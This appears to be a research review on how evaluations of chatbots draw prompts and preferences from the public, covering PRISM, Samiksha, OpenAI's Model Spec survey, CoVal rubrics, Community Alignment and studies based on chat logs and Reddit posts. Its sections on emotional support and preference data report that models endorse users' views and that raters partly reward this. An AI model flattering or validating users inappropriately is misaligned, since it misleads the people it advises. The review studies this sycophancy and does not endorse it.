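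Müller and colleagues acknowledge that they lost exact control over what the chatbots had to answer because everyone wrote different prompts. In return, the prompts were more varied and drew on each writer's expertise, which can expose a subtle fabrication that a general question wouldn't. They don't claim that the prompts resemble everyday use, since participants worked under supervision and were trying to get the chatbots to make mistakes.

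The loss of control matters less for comparing chatbots than for repeating the study. Each chatbot went to a random set of participants, so easy and hard prompts would tend to even out, though 68 to 85 sessions per chatbot would leave a lot of noise. Müller and colleagues were testing the questionnaire, so they don't make this comparison. Repeating the study would require the original prompts or a new group of writers.

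The benefit of this trade is less certain. The question about the Forest Act draws on knowledge that few researchers have, but another participant asked for the area of Austria, a question anyone could have written. No one checked the chatbots' answers independently, so the scores can't show how many errors the participants caught. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that users can't report errors they don't detect. Researchers could test what expertise adds by having participants rate answers to their own prompts and to prompts from people in other fields, then having specialists count the errors missed in each set.

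### Whom fifteen writers represent

The 15 people who wrote questions for the Samiksha pilot were not a cross-section of the people that health organisations serve, though Hamna and colleagues describe the pilot as representative and true to real use. Many of the people these organisations serve are poor, live in rural areas and have never used a chatbot. The writers all used chatbots regularly and were well suited to writing clear questions. They were aged 19 to 36, and 11 were women. Ten were listed as undergraduates, four as graduates and one as having a high-school education.

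The effect is clearest in the senior care theme, which the researchers defined as caring for older relatives. One example concerns a father who won't stop eating salty snacks. Old people therefore appear in the pilot mainly as a worry to their children. A man of 70 might instead ask whether he really has to give up salt, or how to get his son to stop nagging him about it.

The small number of writers also limits what the 810 questions can show, because each person wrote about 54. By the formula used earlier, even a correlation of 0.1 between scores on one person's questions gives a design effect of 1 + 0.1 × 53 = 6.3. The 270 questions in each language would then give only about as much precision as 43 questions written by 43 different people. The 0.1 is invented, but adding writers would improve precision more than asking the same five people in each language for more questions.

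The organisations supplied the themes, and each theme got the same number of questions. This prevents questions about diet from displacing those about reproductive health and tuberculosis, but it makes an average over the 810 questions a poor guide to typical use. The organisations' representatives said that their impressions were no substitute for hearing from users.

Bhat and colleagues define a community as people who share social, economic, cultural and environmental circumstances, such as the residents of a village or an urban neighbourhood. But they recruited writers by language, and a language like Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers. A Hindi speaker in Delhi may know no more than a researcher about the wells in a village in Bihar. Recruiting all the writers for a question about drinking water from one district would fit the definition better.

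It is easier to defend the claim that community writers are experts in their own experience than the claim that they represent everyone who shares their identity. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) took the first view of its participants, who were blind and partially sighted people in the UK and current and former residents of two Indian states. They helped write the criteria for judging pictures of objects they knew well, such as a guide cane or a Keralan snake boat. On this view, 15 writers are enough to show that a kind of question exists and that models handle it badly, but not how common it is.

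The Collective Intelligence Project hands over more control by letting any group build its own test on a website called Weval. Its *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* lists possible users, including activists in Taiwan who want neutral summaries of policy proposals and Mexican support networks that need a chatbot able to counsel victims of domestic violence in Spanish. A support network can write its test from what it knows about its own clients, without having to represent Mexico as a whole, and can act on the result by choosing a different model.

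The Collective Intelligence Project plans to combine contributions to Weval into composite leaderboards. This is a problem because the rankings would depend on which groups had the time and interest to write tests.

For Samiksha, Hamna and colleagues suggest that the civil-society organisations could say which topics and styles of question are most common in practice, and future rounds could use this to adjust the mix. This is only a partial remedy, because reweighting can't supply missing questions. If nobody over 36 writes any, researchers will have to recruit older people to contribute them.

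## Members of the public rating prompts written by researchers

In other studies, researchers write the prompts, or have a language model write them, and members of the public only judge the answers. These studies don't draw on the public's knowledge of what is worth asking. But because many people see each prompt, the studies can measure how much people disagree about the same answers, which PRISM and HUMAINE mostly couldn't do.

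### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI used this design to compare public opinion with its Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the US. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each judged answers to between 5 and 20 prompts from an imaginary user, without reading the Spec. Hitzig and colleagues, who later used the same data, explain that the prompts were synthetic and based on scenarios covering twelve of the Spec's more debatable principles, such as "Be empathetic" and "Express uncertainty".

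Each prompt came with four answers. A model wrote three of them to reflect different opinions about the best reply, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants ranked the four and explained their ranking. OpenAI then had a newer model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Spec.

People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

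The 80% depends on one model's reading of a document that leaves a lot open to interpretation. OpenAI acknowledges that this model had earlier training on human preferences, so it may have agreed with participants for reasons that have little to do with the Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much the Spec contributed to the agreement. The researchers also based the prompts on the Spec's principles, so the survey was unlikely to reveal a problem that the Spec doesn't mention.

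OpenAI had a researcher read the responses and propose changes to the Spec, and separately had a reasoning model search for patterns of disagreement and test new wording. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. It didn't take the final proposals back to the participants, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their views in them.

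### Full and core rubrics

A ranking shows which answer people prefer but not why. To find out why, OpenAI had participants rate six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10 after each ranking. A positive rating meant that an answer should do what the criterion described, and a negative rating meant that it should avoid it. Ratings further from zero meant that the participant cared more. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. Nobody else saw these, so the "average" rating of each one is a single person's rating.

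Hitzig and colleagues turned the results into the CoVal dataset. After they removed unclear and irrelevant material, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained. The full version keeps all the usable criteria for each prompt, about 15 on average, even if they conflict. The core version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt. A language model helped merge and reword them, and people reviewed its work.

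One prompt asks whether universal basic income would help the US economy. Its full rubric has 13 criteria, and its core rubric has four.

| Core criterion, in brief | Similar criteria in the full rubric |
|---|---|
| Cite statistics and evidence from real trials, including foreign ones | Four separate requests for data, past examples or research from other countries |
| Give thorough pros and cons so that users can decide for themselves | Requests for both sides, and a negative rating for taking a one-sided stance |
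| Do not imply that less well-off people are lazy | A negative rating for hinting at this |
| Discuss the effect on work, including how a subsistence-level income could preserve incentives | A request to take work incentives seriously, and a suggestion that the income should prevent starvation without covering all the bills |

The core rubric is much easier to use, since an answer that met all 13 criteria would be far too long. But it leaves out some requests, such as a short history of the idea, and it can give one person's opinion a lot of weight. For example, one of the four core criteria includes a version of the suggestion about preventing starvation, which reads like a participant's own policy proposal.

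An answer's score on the core rubric is simply the share of criteria it meets. With the full rubric, each criterion that the answer meets contributes

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

and researchers divide the total by the highest achievable score. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria with more raters, but not in proportion. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that only its author rated, at 10, also contributes 10. A single enthusiast can therefore have as much influence on the score as 16 people who mildly agree with one another.

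### How well the rubrics predict choices

Hitzig and colleagues tested the rubrics on new answers to 140 of the prompts. They recruited 982 raters, including 685 from the original study. For each prompt, raters ranked three answers: the crowd's original favourite, a version a model had rewritten to meet up to three more criteria from the full rubric, and a version the model had rewritten the same number of times just to be clearer and more helpful.

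When two answers had different rubric scores, an individual rater preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rubrics agreed more often with the crowd's combined ranking, with the full rubric ordering about 75% of pairs the same way and the core rubric 76%.

Both figures can be right because people disagree. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B in every pair. A rubric that always picks the majority's favourite will match the crowd every time but individual raters only 60% of the time. No rubric that makes the same prediction for everyone could match individuals more often. The low figure for individuals therefore partly reflects how divided people were.

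The figure for the crowd may overstate how well the rubric matches the crowd's order, because one of the three answers had been tailored to the rubric. If the crowd liked that answer best, the rubric would get two of the three pairs right without distinguishing between the other two answers. On the four original answers, the full rubric matched the crowd's order in only 61% of pairs and the core rubric in 58%, even though the people who ranked those answers had also supplied the ratings. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing the two tests directly because the tests used different sets of answers. But the original answers differed more in their scores, which should have made them easier to rank. The lower figures are probably a better guide to how well the rubric would score answers that nobody has tailored to it.

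### How similar answers hide disagreement

Raters can express a preference only if the answers they are shown differ in a way they care about. Meta's researchers studied this in a large survey. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular reply. If all four answers are secular, religious raters can only pick the one with the best wording. The data will then look as though religious and secular people want the same thing.

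The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and chose one of four answers to each. One was the normal answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers had picked the other three to represent the two ends of a scale of values and a balanced middle.

Most prompts used one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy. Zhang and colleagues coded each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's codes on each scale.

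The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the scales. In every country, people's scores were spread widely around the middle, while the models' English answers all leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's scores were at least as high on both scales as the lowest model scores. The models matched 41% of human preferences in this sense, which doesn't mean that a model gave people the answer they wanted on 41% of prompts.

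The figure leaves out every case in which a participant chose the normal Llama answer. Participants did so 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the Llama answer usually leaned towards secular or self-expression values, which gave that side two of the four options. But the exclusion also removes the cases in which people were happy with what a model would ordinarily tell them. Including those choices shifts people's scores towards self-expression and would probably raise the share matching the models, though many people in every country still lean towards survival values.

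Excluding the Llama answers also makes each person's score less reliable. An American who saw 20 prompts would have had about 14 on these two scales and picked something other than the Llama answer on five or six of them, leaving fewer than three choices per scale. With so few choices, people's scores would be widely spread even if they chose at random. Each model's score was averaged over far more prompts, so the models would cluster more tightly whatever their values. Some of the contrast between varied people and uniform models is therefore noise. The stronger part of the finding is that all the models leaned the same way, which noise doesn't explain.

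The small number of prompts is another limitation, and having 15,000 participants does not make up for it. There are only about six prompts for each of the ten kinds of use, which include writing, recommendations and personal advice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these prompts may not be representative.

#### Asking for answers that differ

Researchers usually get several answers to a prompt by running one or more models repeatedly, with some randomness in the choice of words. The answers may still express the same values in different words. When Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four answers this way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and only 30% contained an answer that leaned towards survival values.

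Zhang and colleagues then asked a model to write all four answers at once and told it the answers should "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-leaning answer rose to 53%, though the instruction didn't name either scale. They call the method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

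To see whether this matters for training, they used prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o play a rater who always chose, for example, the most traditional answer. They trained a small Llama model on those choices and compared it with the untrained version. The trained model gave the more traditional answer in 56% of comparisons when GPT-4o had chosen between PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, and in 81% when it had chosen between deliberately varied answers from a single model. Because GPT-4o made all the choices, the experiment shows what a model can learn from each set of answers, but doesn't show whether people would like the trained model's answers.

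Varied answers are useful for finding out what people want, but much less useful for ranking existing models, because users would seldom see some of these answers. A study that ranks models has to use the answers the models normally give, even if those are very similar.

#### Ready-made and personal prompts in one dataset

Zhang and colleagues then built Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. It contains ready-made prompts and prompts that the annotators wrote. A Llama model wrote 1,146 ready-made prompts in English, and professionals translated them. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, counting all the languages, so researchers can measure disagreement directly. Annotators also explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons.

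This dataset would be useful for testing whether people judge answers to their own questions differently, since the same annotators worked on both kinds of prompt. Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison. The comparison would need care because the two kinds of prompt cover different subjects. The researchers told the model to avoid health, politics and several other sensitive areas in the ready-made prompts, but they gave annotators PRISM's values instruction, which includes politics among its suggested topics. Annotators also did the ready-made prompts first, so they had more practice by the time they wrote their own. A researcher could match prompts by topic and then check, for example, whether people were more likely to reject the normal Llama answer when they had written the question.

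### Slider, ranking, choice or rubric

How researchers collect preferences also affects what they can learn. Suppose Ruth would score four answers to a researcher's version of her dilemma about her father at 82, 80, 35 and 10 on a slider like PRISM's. The table shows how much of this information each method would record.

| Method | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | All four scores, including the large gap after the second | Whether Ruth's 80 means the same as someone else's 80 |
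| Ranking | The order of all four, which gives six ordered pairs | That the top two are almost equal and the others are far behind |
| Best of four | That the first answer beats each of the others | The order of the other three |
| Choice between the top two | That the first beats the second | How close the choice was, and everything about the other two |
| Rubric | A reason, such as "Don't make me feel guilty", rated 9 | Anything she likes or dislikes but can't put into words |

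When two answers are nearly equal, a forced choice can turn a trivial difference into a clear win. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) therefore asked people how strongly they preferred one answer to another. Ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later and chose the same side in 68% of 75 cases. They did so in 17 of the 29 cases where they had first called an answer only slightly better, which is not much better than chance, and in 34 of the other 46. With so few participants, the gap could be due to chance, though it is in the direction one would expect. The researchers used only the strong preferences when they tested models.

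A tie button like HUMAINE's addresses part of this problem. Asking raters how strong their preference is addresses more of it and takes only a moment longer.

Votes don't include reasons, so researchers may try to infer them afterwards. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) used a language model to suggest preferences that could explain votes on Chatbot Arena. Human annotators and three language models largely agreed with the suggestions. This agreement is good evidence that the suggested reasons are plausible, but the original voters may have had others.

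Rubrics collect people's reasons directly, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that the ready-made criteria may have influenced what participants thought of, and that a model could score well by addressing the criteria superficially. The rubrics also matched the original rankings only modestly, which suggests that the criteria miss much of what makes people prefer an answer. This is a strong argument for collecting both rubrics and rankings, as OpenAI did, because a rubric alone might describe preferences that people don't act on.

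A choice between two answers, with a tie button and a measure of how strongly raters prefer their choice, is probably the best simple method for comparing models, because it takes raters little effort and separates close calls from clear ones. Sliders are better for finding out how satisfied people are. Researchers who want to change how a model behaves also need raters' reasons, from a rubric or from written explanations like those in Community Alignment.

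### When a stranger judges for the writer

People who rate answers to a researcher's prompt have to imagine what the user wants. In one of Meta's prompts, the user asks what electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece. A real aunt or uncle would know whether the child already has a tablet and how her parents feel about screens. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have used different criteria to judge answers to prompts they had written themselves.

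The problem is more serious in a CoVal prompt written as if by a parent who wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The prompt doesn't say what those beliefs are, and the parent is fictional, so no one can ask. The core rubric's criteria include affirming that same-sex relationships are equally legitimate, encouraging unconditional love and supplying at least three conversation starters, but not finding out what the parent believes. One of the two models that Hitzig and colleagues compared did ask, and it got no credit. A real parent, liberal or conservative, might have valued that question most. The raters may be right about how a model should treat the subject, but their criteria don't show what a parent who sent this prompt would want.

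Strangers have some trouble telling what a writer has in mind. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared writers' labels for the emotions in their own texts with labels from outsiders. Neither human annotators nor language models matched the writers' labels well, though the models almost always did better than the humans. Human annotators did better when demographically similar to the writer. Recognising an emotion is a different task from judging advice, but someone who mistakes exhaustion for anger will probably also misjudge which reply would help.

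Strangers also disagree about what a user would like. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators read pairs of conversations and chose which system the user would find more satisfying, or "About the same". They agreed with each other only 47% of the time. With ties excluded, agreement rose to 65%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Two LLM judges agreed with the annotators somewhat more than the annotators agreed with each other. But people and models could share the same wrong idea of what users like, so this agreement doesn't show that any of them guessed the user's view correctly.

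On PRISM's conversations, by contrast, outsiders' scores were almost the same on average as the writers' own. Outsiders' mistakes may cancel out over many conversations, so a study that ranks models over thousands of prompts can probably use outside raters. A study of whether models understand people like Ruth needs ratings from the people who wrote the messages, or at least from raters who know what the writers left out.

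Researchers could measure how strangers' ratings differ from those of prompt writers by having people write prompts, rate the answers and describe the background to their questions. Two groups of strangers would then rate the same answers, one with the description and one without. If the description brought the strangers' ratings much closer to the writers', missing context would be the main reason for the gap. If it made little difference, the cause would more likely be differences in taste, or the writers' wish to hear what suits them.

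### Whether people like what is good for them

All these methods measure what people like, but an answer can be pleasant and still be wrong or harmful. This worry is greatest for emotional support.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people venting or seeking advice. The model answered each post three times: in its default manner, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Two LLM judges then checked whether each answer soothed the person, offered another way to see the situation, or endorsed the person's own account of events or judgement of others. Both roles made the answers more soothing. As a friend, the model endorsed more and offered fewer new perspectives than it did by default, while as a therapist it did the opposite.

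The researchers showed 94 American adults a sample of these answers. The adults rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, averaging 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. They also often failed to notice endorsement when asked about it directly. Of 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both identified, a majority of the adults spotted 18 (60%).

This is weaker evidence against preference than it first appears. With only 30 instances, the true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. The trained raters didn't agree very well about endorsement (kappa 0.40). The friend and the therapist differed by only about a third of a standard deviation in endorsement, so people may have rated them equally because the difference was too small to matter. Endorsement can also be the right response, for example when someone's boss has treated them unfairly, and the study didn't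 measure whether any answers did harm. The study does show that an average helpfulness rating doesn't reveal how readily a model takes the user's side.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) checked three large collections of preferences for signs that people generally reward agreement. An LLM judge scored how far each answer agreed with the user, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. The researchers then compared the preferred answers with the rejected ones.

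| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic | Crowdworkers imagining they had made the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Paid annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People had a fairly small preference for agreement. Excluding ties, they chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this was harmless, because agreeing with a user who is right is good behaviour. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked only at agreement that the judge considered inappropriate, preferred answers contained it more often than rejected ones by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

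Some cases were worse than the averages suggest. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the judge considered invalid, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment participants favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. The measurements are also rough. When the researchers repeated the scoring with two other LLM judges, any two judges agreed on which answer was more agreeable, or on a tie, only 54 to 61% of the time. All three judges still found an overall preference for agreement in every dataset, and errors like these tend to make a real preference look smaller than it is.

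Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the result depends on who the raters are, what examples they see and what they are told to do. That fits the data, but all three differ between the datasets, so the comparison can't show which matters most. If the instructions matter a lot, researchers could easily address this by giving the same answers to two groups, asking one which answer they like and the other which would be better for the user.

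People can also prefer a less accurate answer, but this should happen less often when they can check. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters compared pairs of answers with the source material in front of them. They called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. In the other 57, they preferred the answer that an LLM judge had scored as more correct 41 times and the less correct one 16 times. This is considerably better than chance, though the sample is small and the judge may have made mistakes.

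The best argument for judging answers by people's preferences is that some questions have no other standard. No expert can settle whether an answer about basic income should take a side, or how blunt a chatbot should be with someone who has just lost a parent. Clinical training helps with parts of the second question, but not with how much honesty a particular person wants. On these questions, a survey of the people who will use the system is better evidence than the preferences of a few researchers.

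OpenAI treated the public's preferences as non-binding evidence. Its participants had judged individual answers without considering wider effects, such as whether a permissive rule would make mass political manipulation easier, and OpenAI considered those risks before changing the Spec. This is sensible, although it leaves the company to decide when the public's preferences count.

Many judgements involve both a choice the public can make and facts it can't easily check. Participants in the CoVal study wanted an answer about basic income to cite evidence from real trials. They were entitled to ask for that, but few could have told whether the statistics in an answer were right. In an evaluation, the public could write the criteria and someone who knows the trials could then check the figures.

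## Scenarios taken from chat logs and forum posts

A language model invented the parent in the CoVal prompt, so nobody can ask the parent what "our beliefs" means. Other researchers start with messages from real people who wanted an answer. These users chose their own topics and wording, without instructions from a researcher. But each collection includes only messages from people who used a particular website and let their messages be recorded.

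### Public chat logs

Two early collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, each contain around a million conversations, and many later studies draw on them. The Allen Institute for AI, a US research non-profit, collected WildChat through two free chatbots it hosted on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In return for free access, users agreed twice to let researchers collect and publish their conversations. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports that WildChat contains 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena.

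*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that people who look for a chatbot on a developers' website are probably more technical than most users. They had also just agreed to have their conversations published, which would put off many people with a painful question. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses WildChat and similar collections to study political conversations, but for similar reasons doesn't use them to estimate how often AI users in general discuss politics.

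These logs are also getting old. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports OpenAI figures in which practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, and coding help has fallen to 4.6%. Even a log that matched ChatGPT's users perfectly in early 2024 would have the wrong mix of requests today.

More recent projects ask people to donate their chat histories. Donors wrote most of their messages before they knew a researcher would read them, so they were less likely to be writing for an audience, though people with embarrassing histories can still decline. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) recruited donors through Prolific and paid them $5 for their conversations. Donors needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so the sample leaves out occasional users. The researchers don't share the data and will delete it within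 three years of finishing the project.

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* is much larger, with 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from an opt-in US panel between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the most common subject, at about one conversation in ten. The project's website publishes totals but not the conversations. Other researchers could use the totals to reweight their own results by topic, but they would need prompts from elsewhere.

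Privacy is a good reason for this. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, reports that policymakers lack information about real use, but also warns that people type things into chatbots that they don't expect anyone to share. A user's consent also doesn't cover the other people in the conversation. If Ruth donated her chats, she would be sharing her father's illness and her brother's death, and her father can't consent. A relative might still recognise the family with the names removed.

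The AI Observatory, a project led by researchers from Stanford and MIT, pools conversations that people have consented to share. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that it combines seven datasets, with 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 models from 2023 to 2025. Its founders want an independent check on AI companies' own usage reports. Pooling makes it easier to compare models and to notice when one dataset is unusual, but it can't correct for people who are missing from all seven.

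AI companies could avoid the problem of relying on volunteers by sampling from all their users. In a pilot in spring 2026, Anthropic analysed about 250,000 Claude conversations each for researchers at Stanford and Oxford, and 250,000 coding sessions for the evaluation group METR. This is a large step forward, but the samples excluded business customers, and Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the set-up of each analysis before it ran.

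### How logged requests differ from benchmark items

*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compared about 6,000 logged questions about climate with about 3,100 items from ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from textbooks. The logs came from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and a climate chatbot for the French public. About 60% of the benchmark's content was fact lookup, roughly 40 percentage points more than in the logs. Users more often wanted advice or help with writing, and they asked about climate policy and the switch to clean energy, which the benchmark barely covered.

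Some of this is unsurprising, because ClimaQA tests graduate-level science. But when Liu and colleagues looked only at questions about atmospheric science, people still wanted different kinds of help than the benchmark tested. The study didn't run any models, so it doesn't show whether a benchmark closer to the logs would rank them differently.

Logged prompts can be longer or shorter than designed ones, depending on how researchers select them. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compared MT-Bench, a set of 80 designed questions, with WildBench, which contains 1,024 prompts from chat logs. The WildBench prompts averaged 499 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while the MT-Bench prompts averaged 92. But WildBench is a selection of challenging tasks from over a million logs, so its average doesn't show that typical users write long prompts.

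Filtering for prompts that are easy to score has a similar effect. *K-Bench* (2026) describes RealClawBench, a benchmark with 281 tasks taken from real sessions between developers and AI agents. Each task needed a result that a program could check, which rules out most requests for advice. K-Bench includes requests that no program can check, so its scores depend entirely on its judges.

In coding, real requests are shorter and much vaguer than benchmark items. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the opening requests from 718 real coding sessions with the problem descriptions in two versions of SWE-bench, a widely used test in which models fix bugs or add features to existing software. Eighty-eight percent of the real requests stated the problem and little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions. The benchmark descriptions often also explained how to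 reproduce a bug or what the software should do instead, and most were formal, while most real requests were casual.

Kim and colleagues took 381 benchmark tasks, removed the details that real users seldom give, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite the rest in a casual style. The software and the correct fix stayed the same. Seven models solved an average of 46.8% of the tasks with the original descriptions and 40.4% with the rewritten ones.

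DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed first in the ranking and MiniMax M3 stayed last, while MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second. MiMo finished only half a point ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus, which is less than either model's variation between runs, so its lead could easily be noise. The fall in scores is much clearer because it affected every model.

Kim and colleagues also tested what caused the fall. Saying what the software should do raised success on bug fixes by 8 points. Giving the steps for reproducing the bug made no measurable difference, and casual wording had only small effects. The models had to work from a single message, though. A real developer could answer a question or correct a wrong guess, so the loss in practice may be smaller.

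### Naturalism and control

Chat logs alone couldn't have separated these causes, because people who write vague requests may also have easier or harder problems. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026), an account of a workshop on public feedback about AI, describes the choice between logs and studies as a trade-off between naturalism and control. Logs record what people typed, but not why they asked or what happened afterwards. In a study, researchers can ask about both and give everyone the same task, but the participants then have less reason to care about the answer.

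*ChatBench* (2025) is one of the more controlled studies. Its researchers recruited people on Prolific and assigned them 13 exam questions to answer in a row with a chatbot's help. This let the researchers compare the participants' results with the chatbot's own score on the same questions. They acknowledge that participants might behave differently if they actually wanted to know the answers.

Kim and colleagues avoided some of this trade-off by measuring how real requests differ from designed ones, then recreating those differences while keeping everything else constant. This works well for finding out why scores change, although no user wrote the prompts given to the models. It would be harder to do for Ruth's dilemma, which has no hidden correct fix to test against.

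### Everyday dilemmas on Reddit

Some collections consist entirely of moral situations. In 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put a demo called Ask Delphi online, where anyone could type a situation and get a moral verdict. Researchers later used about 31,000 of these situations in a dataset called ValuePrism, for which GPT-4 listed the values, rights and duties that might bear on each one. The situations were useful because they came from the public, but people testing such a demo may type something outrageous just to see how it responds.

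People on Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum describe a conflict, usually from their own lives, and other users comment on who was in the wrong. Commenters can blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. The comment with the highest score (upvotes minus downvotes) determines the official verdict.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven models 10,826 of these posts and the forum's definitions of the five verdicts. Each model judged every post three times, except GPT-4, which judged each twice because of the cost. The models are all old now. The table shows some of the results, with agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for systematic disagreement.

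| | Only the other party at fault | Only the poster at fault | Agreement with Reddit | Agreement with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reddit** | 76.4% | 17% | – | – |
| **GPT-4** | 75% | 12.7% | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| **PaLM 2 Bison** | 88.1% | 7.3% | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| **Claude Haiku** | 86.9% | 8.3% | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| **GPT-3.5** | 55.3% | 31.3% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| **Gemma 7B** | 60.8% | 14.7% | −0.03 | 0.41 |
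| **Llama 2 7B** | 1% | 79.2% | −0.29 | 0.37 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 7.6% | 6.2% | −0.52 | 0.71 |

Reddit sided with the poster on 76.4% of posts, so a model that always sided with the poster would match Reddit's verdict that often. A measure that allows for chance is therefore useful here, and by that measure even GPT-4 agreed with Reddit only modestly. Most models agreed with their own verdicts far more than with one another's, so their differences weren't just random variation. When more of the seven models chose one of the two common verdicts, more of the human commenters had usually chosen it too.

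Reddit's verdict comes from one popular comment on a forum whose users don't represent the public, so it is neither a correct answer nor a poll. A low score shows that a model's judgments differ from this community's, which might be good.

In one post, an 18-year-old woman with social anxiety asks her sibling to go into a shop and buy her emergency contraception. The sibling, who wrote the post, refuses and tells her to face her fears. The seven models gave four different verdicts. Most treated the case as a question of support versus independence and missed that the need for emergency contraception changed the stakes. The top Reddit comment blamed the sibling because of what the woman needed to buy, saying that a coffee order would be a fine occasion for a lesson in confidence, but that this was "dangerously stupid".

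#### The contrast with the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine scenarios leave out people's histories and their relationships with each other. In the original experiment, members of the public decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Takemoto later used a program to generate many similar choices for language models. In one, the car can kill three elderly people crossing on a red light, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Somebody dies in every Moral Machine scenario, whereas Reddit's posters mostly argue about things like broken promises and privacy.

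Researchers can change the age or number of the victims and calculate how much each characteristic affects the choice. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's test and found that changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed a model's apparent preferences. Takemoto's test had also spread characteristics unevenly between the two labels, so a model's bias towards one label could look like a preference about age or status. With a balanced set of scenarios, some models' choices looked random for several characteristics.

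Oh and Demberg could find and fix the imbalance because a program had generated the scenarios. Nobody can balance the Reddit posts in the same way. Sachdeva and van Nuenen repeated their prompts without rewording them, so GPT-4's self-agreement of 0.85 doesn't show that it would give the same verdicts to reworded prompts.

The narrator of a Reddit post also has an interest in the outcome. The sister in the shop might tell the story differently, and one-sided accounts probably help explain why three-quarters of posters win. This makes the posts a poor test of who was at fault but a realistic test of advice, because chatbots usually get only one side too. Researchers could rewrite a post from the other person's point of view and see whether the model's verdict favours whoever is narrating.

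Models' training data may also include the posts and their verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose posts from October 2022 to March 2023 because they believed these were too recent to be in the training data, though not every developer had published a cutoff date. This precaution doesn't work for newer models, so a test that reused the posts might partly measure memorization. A program can generate new Moral Machine scenarios at any time, although training data will still include descriptions of the original experiment and its results.

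### What people post about chatbots

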